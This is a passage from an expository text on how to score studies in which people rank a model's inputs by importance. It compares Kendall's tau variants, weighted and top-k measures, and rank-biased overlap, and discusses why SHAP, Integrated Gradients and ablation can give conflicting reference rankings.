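So far the reference ranking has had a strict order. If two inputs have equal attributions, neither order is wrong, and their pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The usual remedy is a version of Kendall's statistic called tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}}$$

Here $n_0$ is the total number of pairs, $n_1$ the number tied in the reference ranking and $n_2$ the number tied in the participant's answer.

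Suppose debt and income count as tied, and the participant gives the same answer as before (debt, missed payments, amount requested, income, age of account). The participant still has two pairs in the wrong order, but the pair of debt and income, which was right before, no longer counts as concordant or discordant. That leaves seven concordant and two discordant pairs, so tau-b is $5/\sqrt{9 \times 10} = 5/\sqrt{90}$, or 0.53.

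If the reference ranking has a tie and the participant has to give a strict order, a flawless answer can't get a tau-b of 1. In our example it gets $9/\sqrt{90}$, or 0.95. The simplest fix is to let participants declare ties too. Otherwise the researcher can divide by nine, the number of pairs that have a right answer, which gives 5/9, or 0.56, for our participant and 1 for a flawless answer. Statisticians call this version Somers' D.

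There is also a case for the older tau-a, which divides by all ten pairs and gives 0.50. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) explains that Kendall intended tau-a for comparing a ranking with a reference, and tau-b for measuring agreement between two rankings when neither is a reference. Tau-a is the average score over every way of breaking the ties. In our example, the answer gets 0.6 if debt is really above income and 0.4 if income is really above debt, which average to 0.5.

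That reasoning favors tau-a for a ranking test only if tied inputs have a true order that we don't know. If the model really relies on debt and income equally, they have no true order, and it makes more sense to leave the pair out. Most readers expect tau-b. It works well for comparing conditions as long as both use the same cases, because the highest possible score is then the same in both. Researchers should print the formula they used, since the name alone isn't reliable. Wang and colleagues, for example, call their coefficient tau-b but print a formula that divides by all pairs.

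Researchers shouldn't break ties by an arbitrary rule, such as the order of the columns in the data. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by document number made search rankings look more similar than they were, because tied documents then came in the same order in both lists. A ranking study could have the same problem if the answer form lists the inputs in column order and some participants leave them in that order.

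### Grouping nearly equal attributions

Near-ties are more common than exact ties, which are rare. If debt had an attribution of 0.226 and income 0.224, a strict reference ranking would put debt first, and a participant who put income first would lose 0.2, as much as for reversing any other pair. Such a small difference hardly matters to the applicant. It may also be a sampling error, because SHAP values for complicated models are usually estimated from random samples, and another sample might reverse the order. It is better to treat such inputs as tied.

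Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* when comparing rankings from several attribution methods. They set the threshold at 1% of the range between the highest and lowest scores. They then went down the sorted list and started a new group whenever a score was more than the threshold below the highest score in the current group.

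In the loan example the attributions range from 0.40 to 0.05, so the threshold would be 0.0035 and all five inputs would stay separate. To tie debt and income, which differ by 0.05, the threshold would have to be at least 0.05. But that would also tie the amount requested and the age of the account, which differ by the same amount, and our participant's tau-b would drop to $4/\sqrt{80}$, or 0.45. A proportional rule that ties two inputs when the smaller attribution is at least three quarters of the larger one would tie only debt and income. The same answer can therefore score 0.60, 0.53 or 0.45, depending on how ties are defined.

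The noise in the attributions is a good basis for the threshold. The researcher can recompute the SHAP values, say, 100 times, each with a fresh random sample, and treat two inputs as tied if their order changes in more than five of the runs. The loan model's attributions are exact, so its threshold has to be based on the user instead. It might be the smallest difference in bar length that people can reliably see, or the smallest difference in risk score that a loan officer would care about. The researcher should fix the threshold before looking at the answers and check whether the conclusions hold with a stricter and a looser one.

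Grouping causes problems when several attributions are close together. For example, with scores of 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.18 and a threshold of 0.05, tying every input to its neighbour puts all four in one group, although the first and last are 0.12 apart. The rule from Levi-Yosefi and colleagues produces two groups of two, but separates 0.26 from 0.22, which are as close as the scores it ties. Scoring by pairs avoids both problems because the researcher can skip each pair closer than the threshold without forming groups.

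We can also weight each pair by the difference between its two attributions instead of using a threshold. Near-ties then have almost no effect on the score. In the loan example, the ten differences add up to 1.70, and our participant's two reversed pairs account for 0.15 and 0.10 of that. The score is 1 − 2 × 0.25/1.70, or 0.71.

### Mistakes at the top and mistakes at the bottom

A participant who swaps missed payments and debt, the two most important inputs, gets the same tau of 0.80 as one who swaps the amount requested and the age of the account, the two least important. Yet the first participant is wrong about the main reason for the rejection, while the second is wrong only about the order of two inputs that together make up 15% of the total attribution. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, raise the same objection to tau in web search, where misplacing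 a highly relevant result should count more than misplacing an irrelevant one.

The problem gets worse with long lists, because most of the pairs are near the bottom. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, ranked the roughly four million pages of English Wikipedia by several measures of importance. The rankings by number of incoming links and by PageRank, Google's early measure of a page's importance, had mostly the same pages in their top 20, but their tau was only 0.75. A third measure, closeness, ranked a remix album by the singer Whigfield fourth. Its tau with a sensible measure that ranked the United States first was 0.92, because the two agreed almost perfectly on the 89% of pages in the well-connected part of Wikipedia. Closeness misranked the other 11%, putting nearly isolated pages at the very top. The same could happen with a text classifier that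 has hundreds of words as inputs, since most words in a text hardly matter.

Vigna's solution is to give each pair a weight that depends on its position. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the positions of two inputs in the reference ranking, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one, then without ties

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i} + \frac{1}{r_j}$$

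For five inputs, the weights add up to 9.13. The top pair has a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so swapping it gives a weighted tau of 1 − 2 × 1.5/9.13, or 0.67. The bottom pair has a weight of 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45, so swapping it gives 0.90. On Wikipedia, weighting raised the agreement between links and PageRank to 0.95 and lowered the agreement between closeness and the sensible measure to 0.28.

Researchers can choose how quickly the weights fall. Vigna also tried a slower, logarithmic decline, which gave results almost the same as plain tau's, and a faster, quadratic one, which put all the sensible measures in near-perfect agreement. Those trials used lists of millions, so they don't settle which weights are best for five inputs. Weighted tau suits studies where participants rank every input and the explanation's purpose makes the top inputs matter more, such as when an applicant wants to know the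 main reasons for a rejection. It is a poor choice for the regulator who wants people to understand that the postcode barely counts.

Rank-biased overlap, from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, also favours the top of the list but doesn't use pairs. At each depth $d$, it takes the share $A_d$ of the top $d$ inputs that the two rankings have in common, and then computes a weighted average:

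$$RBO = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

The number $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights fall. Our participant's ranking (debt, missed payments, amount requested, income, age of account) has the wrong input in first place. Its top two are the right two inputs in some order, its top three include two of the right three, and its top four and top five contain all the right inputs. The shares are therefore 0, 1, 2/3, 1 and 1, and they stay at 1 after that. The result is 0.46 with $p$ = 0.5 and 0.87 with $p$ = 0.9, a value that Corsi and Urbano use in one of their comparisons.

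A gap this large makes the choice of $p$ hard to defend for short lists. A worse problem is that, with $p$ = 0.9, a participant who gives the exact reverse of the correct order for five inputs gets 0.74. This happens because two complete rankings of the same five inputs always agree at depth five, and most of the weight is at that depth and beyond. Vigna points out that rank-biased overlap isn't a correlation, and that the usual requirement that a reversed list should get the lowest possible score doesn't apply to it. Webber and colleagues designed it for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their items. It would suit a study in which people read a long text and list, in order, however many words they think mattered to the model.

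### Scoring only the top inputs

When participants rank only the first few inputs, as Weber had them do, plain tau no longer works, because it needs both rankings to contain the same inputs. The simplest alternative is top-$k$ overlap, the share of the correct top $k$ that the participant also named:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_k \cap U_k|}{k}$$

where $T_k$ is the set of the top $k$ inputs in the reference ranking and $U_k$ is the participant's. If our participant had stopped after three inputs, the answer would have been debt, missed payments and the amount requested. Two of those are in the correct top three, so the overlap is 2/3.

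This is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would average $k/n$, which is 3/5 here. The lowest possible score is 1/3, since any two sets of three out of five inputs share at least one. With three out of 20 inputs, guessing averages only 0.15, so the measure is much more informative. Krishna and colleagues call this measure "feature agreement". They report that data scientists typically looked at the top five to ten inputs for each prediction, and overlap fits that habit if users only need to know which inputs to look at. They also define a stricter version that counts an input only if it is in exactly the right position. Our participant scores zero on that version, which is harsh for someone who picked two of the three right inputs.

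Overlap takes no account of order. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, object that it would treat two top-ten lists as very close even if one were the reverse of the other. They extend tau's method of counting reversed pairs to lists that share only some of their items. The distance is a sum of penalties over all pairs of inputs that appear in either list:

$$K^{(p)} = \sum_{\{i,j\}} \bar K^{(p)}_{ij}$$

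The penalty for a pair of inputs is 1 if the two lists imply opposite orders and 0 if they imply the same order. An input on a list counts as ahead of any input missing from it. This rule determines the penalty for every pair except those where both inputs are on one list and neither is on the other. Those pairs get a penalty of $p$ (unrelated to the $p$ of rank-biased overlap), which can be set to 0 to assume the lists agree or 1/2 to treat agreement and disagreement as equally likely.

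The reference list is missed payments, debt, income, and the participant's is debt, missed payments, amount requested. The lists disagree on the order of missed payments and debt. They also disagree on income and the amount requested, because the reference list includes only income and the participant's includes only the amount requested. All other pairs agree, so the distance is 2. A participant who answers missed payments, amount requested, age of account gets four full penalties, plus $p$ for debt and income and $p$ for the amount requested and the age of the account, for a distance of 5 if $p$ is 1/2. The worst possible answer in this example has a distance of 9, so dividing by 9 and subtracting from 1 turns the two distances into scores of 0.78 and 0.44. Kendall's tau is the best of the top-$k$ measures when participants put their short list in order and the order matters.

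The remaining measure uses the attributions themselves. It adds up the sizes of the attributions in the participant's top $k$ and divides by the total:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in U_k} |a_j|}{\sum_{j} |a_j|}$$

Our participant's top three inputs have attributions of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10, and the five attributions add up to 1.00 in absolute value, so the share is 0.75. The highest possible share is 0.85, and three inputs chosen at random would average 0.60. Someone who named missed payments, the amount requested and the age of the account would get 0.55.

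The share is a good choice when many inputs have similar attributions, because replacing one input with a nearly equal one barely changes the share, and the researcher doesn't need a threshold. But it ignores order within the top $k$, and if one input accounts for most of the total, anyone who names that input will score well. It also depends on the sizes of the attributions, which data scientists don't consider comparable across methods, so a share based on SHAP shouldn't be averaged with one based on Integrated Gradients.

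The measures give quite different verdicts on the same three answers:

| Measure | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped | Our participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tau | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Weighted tau | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Rank-biased overlap ($p$ = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top-3 distance (0 is best) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of attribution in top 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

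Suppose one explanation leads people to swap the top two inputs and another leads them to swap the bottom two. The two explanations score the same on plain tau, but the second scores nearly twice as high as the first on rank-biased overlap. A researcher who computes all six measures after the study can pick whichever one favors their preferred explanation. Researchers should therefore choose a measure before collecting data, based on what the users need to know. Plain tau is a reasonable default when participants rank every input in a short list, and weighted tau is worth reporting with it if the top of the list matters most.

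## Whether attribution scores can serve as the correct answer

Every measure so far assumes that the reference ranking correctly shows what the model relies on, which is premise 1 of the argument behind the test. But even someone who knows a model's whole formula can rank its inputs in more than one way, because "relies on" can mean several things and attribution methods differ in which of them they measure. This problem is easy to miss with the loan model, because anyone can check the attributions against its five weights.

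### What the methods compute

SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the model's $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when someone knows only the inputs in the set $S$. The Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

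where $N$ is the set of all inputs. The square brackets contain the change in expected output when input $j$ joins the known ones. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$, so the sum is the average change over all orders.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline $x'$ and the model's gradient, which is its sensitivity to a small change in each input:

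$$IG_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

SHAP with a single baseline runs the model only on mixtures in which each input has either its actual value or its baseline value, whereas this integral uses the points on the straight line between the baseline and the case.

A deletion test is simpler. The researcher replaces an input with a neutral value, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues use a version they call single-column ablation, which does this for each column of a database and averages the absolute change over all cases. Other deletion tests remove several top-ranked inputs at once, or remove all the others.

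### How the order can reverse

For the model $f = 2a + 3b$ and a case with $a = 5$ and $b = 2$, the ranking of the inputs depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, $a$ contributes 2 × 5 = 10 and $b$ contributes 3 × 2 = 6, so $a$ ranks first. With a baseline of $a = 4$ and $b = 0$, $a$ contributes 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 and $b$ still contributes 6, so $b$ ranks first. Tau between the two rankings is −1. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and single deletions all give these contributions because the model is linear.

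Both baselines are valid, but they explain different things. If $f$ is the price of $a$ apples at $2 and $b$ pears at $3, the zero baseline explains the whole bill of $16, most of which comes from apples. The other baseline is last week's purchase of four apples and no pears. It explains the $8 increase since then, most of which comes from pears.

The loan applicant's ranking also depends on the baseline. Measured from zero instead of from the average applicant, income contributes −0.70, which is larger in size than the contribution of missed payments (0.60) or debt (0.45). This moves income from third place to first, and tau between the old and new reference rankings is 0.6. An applicant with no income and no debts is an odd baseline, but a lender could reasonably compare a rejected applicant with the average accepted one, and that could also change the order.

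Methods can also disagree even when they share a baseline. Suppose another lender accepts anyone with a guarantor, or with both a steady job and savings. An applicant has all three, and the baseline is an applicant with none.

| Score | Guarantor (A) | Job (B) | Savings (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Change in output when this input alone is missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with this input and no other | 1 | 0 | 0 |

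The applicant could reveal the three facts in six orders. The guarantor decides the outcome in four of them, the job in one and the savings in one, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But removing any single fact changes nothing, because the applicant qualifies with either the guarantor alone or the job and savings together. A reference ranking built from single deletions would therefore be a three-way tie at zero, the same result as if the lender had ignored all three facts.

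Integrated Gradients can even reverse the order given by the Shapley values. The method requires a smooth function, so let the inputs vary between 0 and 1 and let $f = A^6 + BC(1 - A^6)$, which matches the lender's rule whenever every input is exactly 0 or 1. From a baseline of all zeros, Integrated Gradients gives 1/4 to the guarantor and 3/8 each to the job and the savings, because $A^6$ stays close to zero for most of the line while $BC$ is already rising. The Shapley values remain 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They are the better summary here, because an applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't. The choice is harder for inputs such as incomes and debts, which can take in-between values.

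### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues published the first systematic study of such disagreement in 2022. They used tabular, text and image data to compare six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP (which estimates SHAP values from a sample of input combinations) and four gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients. One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for at least some defendants.

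The disagreement was worse for text. For a news article classifier, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. Results for images depended on what counted as an input. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 when the inputs were large segments of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when the inputs were single pixels.

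Some of this disagreement follows from how the methods are defined. SmoothGrad agreed closely with the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input's value, but agreement between these two groups was poor. In the shopping example, the plain gradient is 2 for apples and 3 for pears, so pears rank first. Multiplying by the quantities gives 10 for apples and 6 for pears, so apples rank first. The gradient measures what one more pear would cost, which is useful to know but different from the pears' share of the bill.

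Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP most often, in two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared. About a third of the reasons people gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better. If the researcher in a ranking study likewise picks the reference ranking that looks most sensible, participants who ignore the explanation and guess sensibly will score well, and the test will measure plausibility.

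More recent work shows that attribution methods can agree. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues ranked the columns of four relational databases, which covered clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and an events app. They trained two kinds of neural network on eight prediction tasks, half regression (predicting a number) and half classification (predicting a category). Single-column ablation and two estimates of the Shapley value mostly produced similar rankings for regression. Agreement was clearly lower for classification with both kinds of network.

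A fourth method, mask learning, often ranked the columns differently from the other three. It searches for a small set of columns that together preserve the model's predictions, and it tends to give many columns the maximum score. In one Formula 1 task, all four methods gave their top score to drivers' past finishing positions. But under mask learning several columns tied for the top score, and the researchers broke ties alphabetically, so finishing positions was listed fourth. A participant who correctly ranked it first would have lost points because of the tie-breaking rule.

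Levi-Yosefi and colleagues suggest that ablation can often replace Shapley estimates, because it agreed with them so well and ran a median of 9.3 times faster than Kernel SHAP. That is sensible for models like theirs. But as the guarantor example shows, ablation can miss inputs that matter when a model has backup routes to the same answer, and agreement on these eight tasks doesn't rule out such models.

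Deletion tests also could not settle which ranking was right. In a task about patients harmed in clinical trials, the top fifth of columns from Kernel SHAP and from mask learning had a similarity of only 0.68 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Yet removing one method's top columns affected the predictions about as much as removing the other's, and the same was true of keeping only those columns, which can happen when different sets of inputs carry much the same information.

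### When inputs nearly duplicate each other

The loan example assumed independent inputs. Suppose instead that the lender buys the number of missed payments from two credit agencies, whose counts are identical. Training puts a weight of 0.10 on each count instead of 0.20 on one. Every applicant gets the same score as before, so the lender's decisions don't change. But each count now has an attribution of 0.20, below the 0.25 for debt, so missed payments no longer rank first.

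SHAP comes in versions that treat related inputs differently. Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, but in the data postcode reveals income exactly. If SHAP fills in missing inputs as though all inputs were independent, postcode gets a score of zero. If it instead estimates missing inputs from the known ones, postcode is as informative as income, so each gets half the credit. The first version suits a regulator who asks whether the model uses postcodes, and the second suits one who asks whether postcodes predict the model's decisions.

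Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, propose a score for such cases. It measures how much information an input adds about the model's output beyond what a few closely related inputs already supply. Two exact duplicates both score zero, since neither adds information beyond the other. The score would therefore rank the two credit agencies' counts last.

They tested the score on simulated household electricity use, with a formula in which a home's base load had the largest weight and heating and cooling, the fridge and solar power had smaller roles. They then added up to 40 slightly noisy copies of the base load and checked whether each method still put the four original inputs in the same order as before. The comparison included mutual information, which measures how much each input reveals about the output on its own, and PCIR, an earlier score by members of the same team.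 It did not include SHAP. The figures are average values of tau between the rankings before and after:

| Copies added | MCIR | Mutual information | PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.53 | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.53 | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.47 | −0.33 | 0.00 |

MCIR's ranking was the most stable once there were ten or more copies, but it was still far from stable. The experiment also measured stability, not correctness, because it compared each method's ranking with that method's own earlier ranking.

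A further experiment came closer to measuring correctness because the output depended on four known drivers. The data also contained stand-ins correlated with those drivers, and pure noise. Over ten runs, MCIR's top four inputs included 83% of the true drivers on average. A method that retrains the model without each input and measures the loss in accuracy found 78%. Shapley effects, which divide the variation in the output among the inputs, did worst, finding 38% and giving two thirds of the total importance to stand-ins. Yet Shapley effects did best on the deletion test, where removing their highest-ranked inputs damaged predictions slightly more than removing MCIR's.

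This result shouldn't count against SHAP, because Shapley effects are a different quantity and the estimates were rough enough to give some true drivers negative scores. But it shows that a ranking can pass one common check of correctness and fail another.

### Necessary inputs and sufficient inputs

Two rows in the guarantor table correspond to the old distinction between necessary and sufficient inputs. An input is necessary if changing it would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the others would preserve the output. For the rejected loan applicant, the relevant output is the decision. Setting missed payments to the average lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40, and setting debt to the average lowers it to 0.55. Both scores are below the cut-off of 0.60, so each input is necessary for the rejection. With everything else at the average, missed payments give a score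 of 0.70 and a rejection, while debt gives 0.55 and an acceptance, so only missed payments are sufficient. Income, third in the reference ranking, is neither necessary nor sufficient.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues measured both properties for eight language models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, the models matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 prompts that each contained three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice. The models also named the three features that had most influenced each answer.

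The researchers then changed each feature alone and counted how often the answer changed, which gave a necessity score. For a sufficiency score, they kept the feature, removed or masked the other changeable ones, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The two scores ordered the named features differently, with a correlation between the orders of 0.18 to 0.35 for the advisor task and 0.38 to 0.87 for the risk task, depending on the model. Each score came from only three trials per feature, so noise and ties probably account for some of the disagreement.

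The models' own top three were even less reliable. In 58% of answers in the advisor task, at least one feature the model didn't name was more necessary than the least necessary one it did. The figure for sufficiency was also 58%. Researchers sometimes ask a language model which inputs mattered to it because asking is easy, but these results are a strong reason to check the reply before using it as a reference ranking.

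The scores also depended on how the researchers changed a feature. In the risk task, replacing a passage with one from a contrasting category gave the first-named feature an average necessity of 0.71. Replacing it with another passage of the same kind gave the three named features averages of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.31, which barely differ. The replacement plays the same role here as the baseline in Integrated Gradients.

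### The argument against correlating explanations

Some researchers have tested an explanation method's validity by checking whether it agrees with other methods. Many language models compute attention weights, which determine how much each word feeds into the processing of the others, and people had used these weights as explanations. Critics compared the weights with scores from established attribution methods, found weak correlations and concluded that attention doesn't explain a model's predictions. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, objected to this reasoning but took no position on whether attention explains predictions.

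They computed Kendall's tau between attention and five established attribution methods on two kinds of language model and five datasets. Attention correlated weakly with all five methods, but on DistilBERT, the newer model, the five also barely agreed with one another. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, yet their average tau on DistilBERT ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. On the older model, an LSTM, the same two methods reached 0.70 and 0.81 on the film-review datasets. If established methods don't correlate with one another, a new method's failure to correlate with them doesn't show that it is invalid.

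Neely and colleagues gave two more reasons. The first is that explanations that look alike can have uncorrelated rankings. For one film review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau between their rankings was 0.01, presumably because they ordered the other words differently. The second is that the practice assumes a single ideal ranking exists, which nobody has justified. When two words together form a contradiction, for example, it is unclear which should rank higher.

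The lack of agreement between attribution methods is just as much a problem for claims about the model when one of the rankings comes from a person. A participant who learned the SHAP order perfectly might get a tau near zero against Integrated Gradients, and the score wouldn't show which ranking was wrong. But this isn't a problem for the claim that she understood what she saw. If the screen showed SHAP values, the SHAP order is the correct answer to the question of what it showed, and a low score means she failed to learn it.

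The point about similar explanations applies mainly to texts and other cases with many inputs. With five inputs there is no long list of irrelevant words, and the weighted measures described earlier reduce the problem for longer lists. The doubt about a single ideal ranking applies whenever participants can learn about the model in some other way, such as by trying out cases. Someone might correctly understand what happens when each input changes but lose points because the reference ranking is based on contributions from a baseline.

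As a remedy, Neely and colleagues recommend having people check whether explanations match human intuition in the given setting. This would make a ranking test worse, because explanations would be judged by whether they seem plausible rather than whether they are correct.

### Uncertainty in the reference ranking

Software usually estimates SHAP values from a random sample of orderings of the inputs, so the reference ranking contains sampling error even after a researcher has chosen a method and a baseline. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues prove that for their measure of importance, exact Shapley values are intractable to compute even for a linear model on a single table.

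Suppose an input's contribution varies from one order to another with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25 sampled orders, each attribution has a standard error of 0.04. If the errors are independent, two inputs whose true attributions are 0.25 and 0.20 will be ranked incorrectly about 19% of the time. With 100 orders, this falls to about 4%.

If no attribution is off by more than $\eta$, the errors can reverse the order of two inputs only if their true attributions differ by $2\eta$ or less. In the loan ranking, errors of up to 0.03 could reverse two pairs, debt with income and the amount requested with the age of the account. If both were reversed, a participant with perfect knowledge would score 0.6.

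Sengupta and colleagues prove such a result for MCIR. With high probability, the share of reversed pairs is at most $16M\delta/c_0$, where $\delta$ is the largest error in the underlying information estimates, $M$ reflects how many pairs have similar scores, and $c_0$ is a lower limit on the amount of information behind each score. The theorem takes $\delta$ as given, so using it to certify a ranking requires first establishing how accurate the estimates are.

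In practice the errors can be large. Sengupta and colleagues estimated MCIR in two standard ways from the same sample of household data, and the rankings had an average tau of 0.58, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.64. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found tasks on which their two estimates of the same Shapley values gave different rankings, even though further sampling no longer noticeably changed either estimate. They attribute this to differences in how the two methods estimate the values. At least one ranking must still have been wrong, because both methods estimate the same quantity, so a stable estimate can be inaccurate.

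Retraining a model can also change the ranking. Sengupta and colleagues trained a classifier of smartphone movement data on all the training examples and then on half of them. Accuracy fell slightly, from 93.0% to 91.7%, but only 23 of the top 30 features were the same. The rankings may differ because the two models relied on different features, in which case neither ranking is wrong. A reference ranking applies to one trained model, so a developer who updates the model needs a new ranking.

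Recomputing the attributions with fresh samples helps to identify near-ties and also shows how much sampling error affects the scores. The researcher scores the participant against each version of the reference ranking and reports the spread. The average tau between the versions is also worth reporting. If it is 0.8, a participant who reproduces one version exactly will average only 0.8 against the others, so a group average of 0.75 is close to the best anyone could do.

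### Three gaps between model and user

A ranking test involves what the model relies on, what the attributions show and what the user believes. The explanation is correct to the extent that the attributions match what the model relies on. Tau measures how closely the user's beliefs match the attributions. For a loan officer or a regulator, the important question is whether the user's beliefs match what the model relies on, and the test measures that only indirectly, through the attributions.

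If the researcher has settled what importance means, the five loan inputs have a true order, but a faulty attribution method might still reverse two of the ten pairs. A participant who reproduces the faulty chart exactly gets a tau of 1 on the test, but her tau with the true order is 0.6. Another participant, who reverses one of the chart's pairs, gets 0.8 on the test. If his reversal corrects one of the chart's errors, his tau with the true order is 0.8, and he knows the model better than the participant with the perfect score. If it adds a third error, his tau with the true order is 0.4.

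The same reasoning gives limits for any strict rankings. Let $d$ be the share of pairs that two rankings order oppositely, and let $M$, $A$ and $U$ stand for the model, the attributions and the user. Then

$$|d_{MA} - d_{AU}| \;\le\; d_{MU} \;\le\; d_{MA} + d_{AU}$$

A ranking study reports $d_{AU}$, in the form of tau. Without some idea of $d_{MA}$, it leaves $d_{MU}$ wide open.

### What researchers can do about it

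Much of the disagreement disappears when the question is precise. "Which inputs were most important?" has several right answers, but "Which inputs account for most of the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's?" has only one, at least for a linear model with independent inputs. Researchers can easily state the baseline, here the average applicant, in the instructions. Participants' rankings and the attribution scores are then at least based on the same comparison, though estimation errors remain.

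A more thorough solution is to use a model with known weights, as Sanneman and Shah proposed for robots, or artificial data in which each case has a single correct ranking, as Neely and colleagues suggest. This is the best way to find out whether an attribution method works, but the researcher has to design the model with care, because known weights can still allow two orders, as in the shopping example. Knowing the formula behind artificial data isn't enough either, because a model trained on the data may have learned to use a stand-in for one of the formula's inputs. The safest design has independent inputs, some of which the model ignores. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and deletion tests all give the ignored inputs a score of zero, whatever the baseline, so a participant who ranks one of them highly is wrong. This design is less realistic, though, and people may handle a tidy artificial model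 better than a real one.

If a study has to use a real model, the researcher can score answers against several attribution methods. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues recommend checking whether conclusions hold under more than one method. The researcher could count only the pairs that all the chosen methods order the same way. For the loan applicant, the average and zero baselines disagree on whether income outranks missed payments and whether it outranks debt. They agree on the other eight of the ten pairs, and the participant who swapped debt and income gets all eight right.

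Relying on pairs of inputs that the attribution methods rank the same way is better than averaging their scores, because the methods measure different things. But agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are closely related. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, so agreement between those two adds little support beyond what one gives alone. This approach may also be unfair to participants who have seen only SHAP values, since they can't know when another method ranks a pair differently.

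The remaining option is to claim only that participants understood the explanation. This claim does not depend on premise 1, because the attributions on the screen are then the right answer by definition. It would suit the robot study, whose attributions measured only sensitivity to small changes in the laser readings. If the robot has already stopped in front of a chair, a small change in the readings may not affect what it does, so the chair could rank low even though it is the reason the robot stopped. Participants who learned the outlines well would then be wrong about why the robot stopped.

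For most published designs, the evidence supports only the smaller claim. People could do equally well with randomly generated attributions, provided the display was clear. Researchers who want to say that users understood the model therefore have to measure the attributions' correctness separately and report it next to tau. Baer and colleagues ran an experiment that varied the correctness of the explanations people saw.

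## Prior beliefs and misreading of explanations

Even if the reference ranking is correct, a high score supports an explanation only if the participant's ranking expresses a belief about the model (premise 2) and the explanation caused that belief (premise 3). Participants' prior knowledge and assumptions can undermine both premises. Low scores are ambiguous too, because a participant may have tried to follow the explanation but misread it.

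### What the names of the inputs give away

An input's name can reveal a lot about its importance. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) showed this with language models in place of people. The researchers gave a language model the name of an input, such as blood pressure, and the outcome to predict, such as heart failure, but none of the data, and asked it to score the input's importance from 0 to 1. They then trained an ordinary prediction model on the data, ranked the inputs by their average absolute SHAP values, and used tau to compare the two rankings.

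They did this with five language models and 14 datasets, on topics such as credit, diabetes and house prices. The scores based on names correlated with SHAP and other common measures of importance, and tau was generally higher for larger language models. No single measure consistently matched the scores best.

GPT-4, the largest of the five, could also choose inputs for a prediction model. On a German credit dataset, a simple model trained on GPT-4's choices had an average score of 0.756, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best of ten methods that analysed the data reached 0.750, and inputs chosen at random gave 0.697. On another credit dataset, GPT-4's choices scored 0.750, compared with 0.789 for the best method and 0.704 for random choice.

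People who know a field can presumably guess which of a model's inputs matter, just as participants in the robot study could often tell which obstacles mattered without seeing the outlines.

The language models in *LLM-Select* date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may well guess better. But a language model can't always guess the ranking from the inputs' names. In the intensive-care study described earlier, for example, a language model's rankings agreed only moderately with the SHAP-based ones. Jeong and colleagues warn that their method may fail when the patterns in the data contradict what the names suggest. Those cases are the most informative for a ranking test. A researcher can look for them before recruiting anyone by asking a language model to rank the inputs. If its guesses match the reference ranking, participants' guesses may match too.

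### Ranking before and after the explanation

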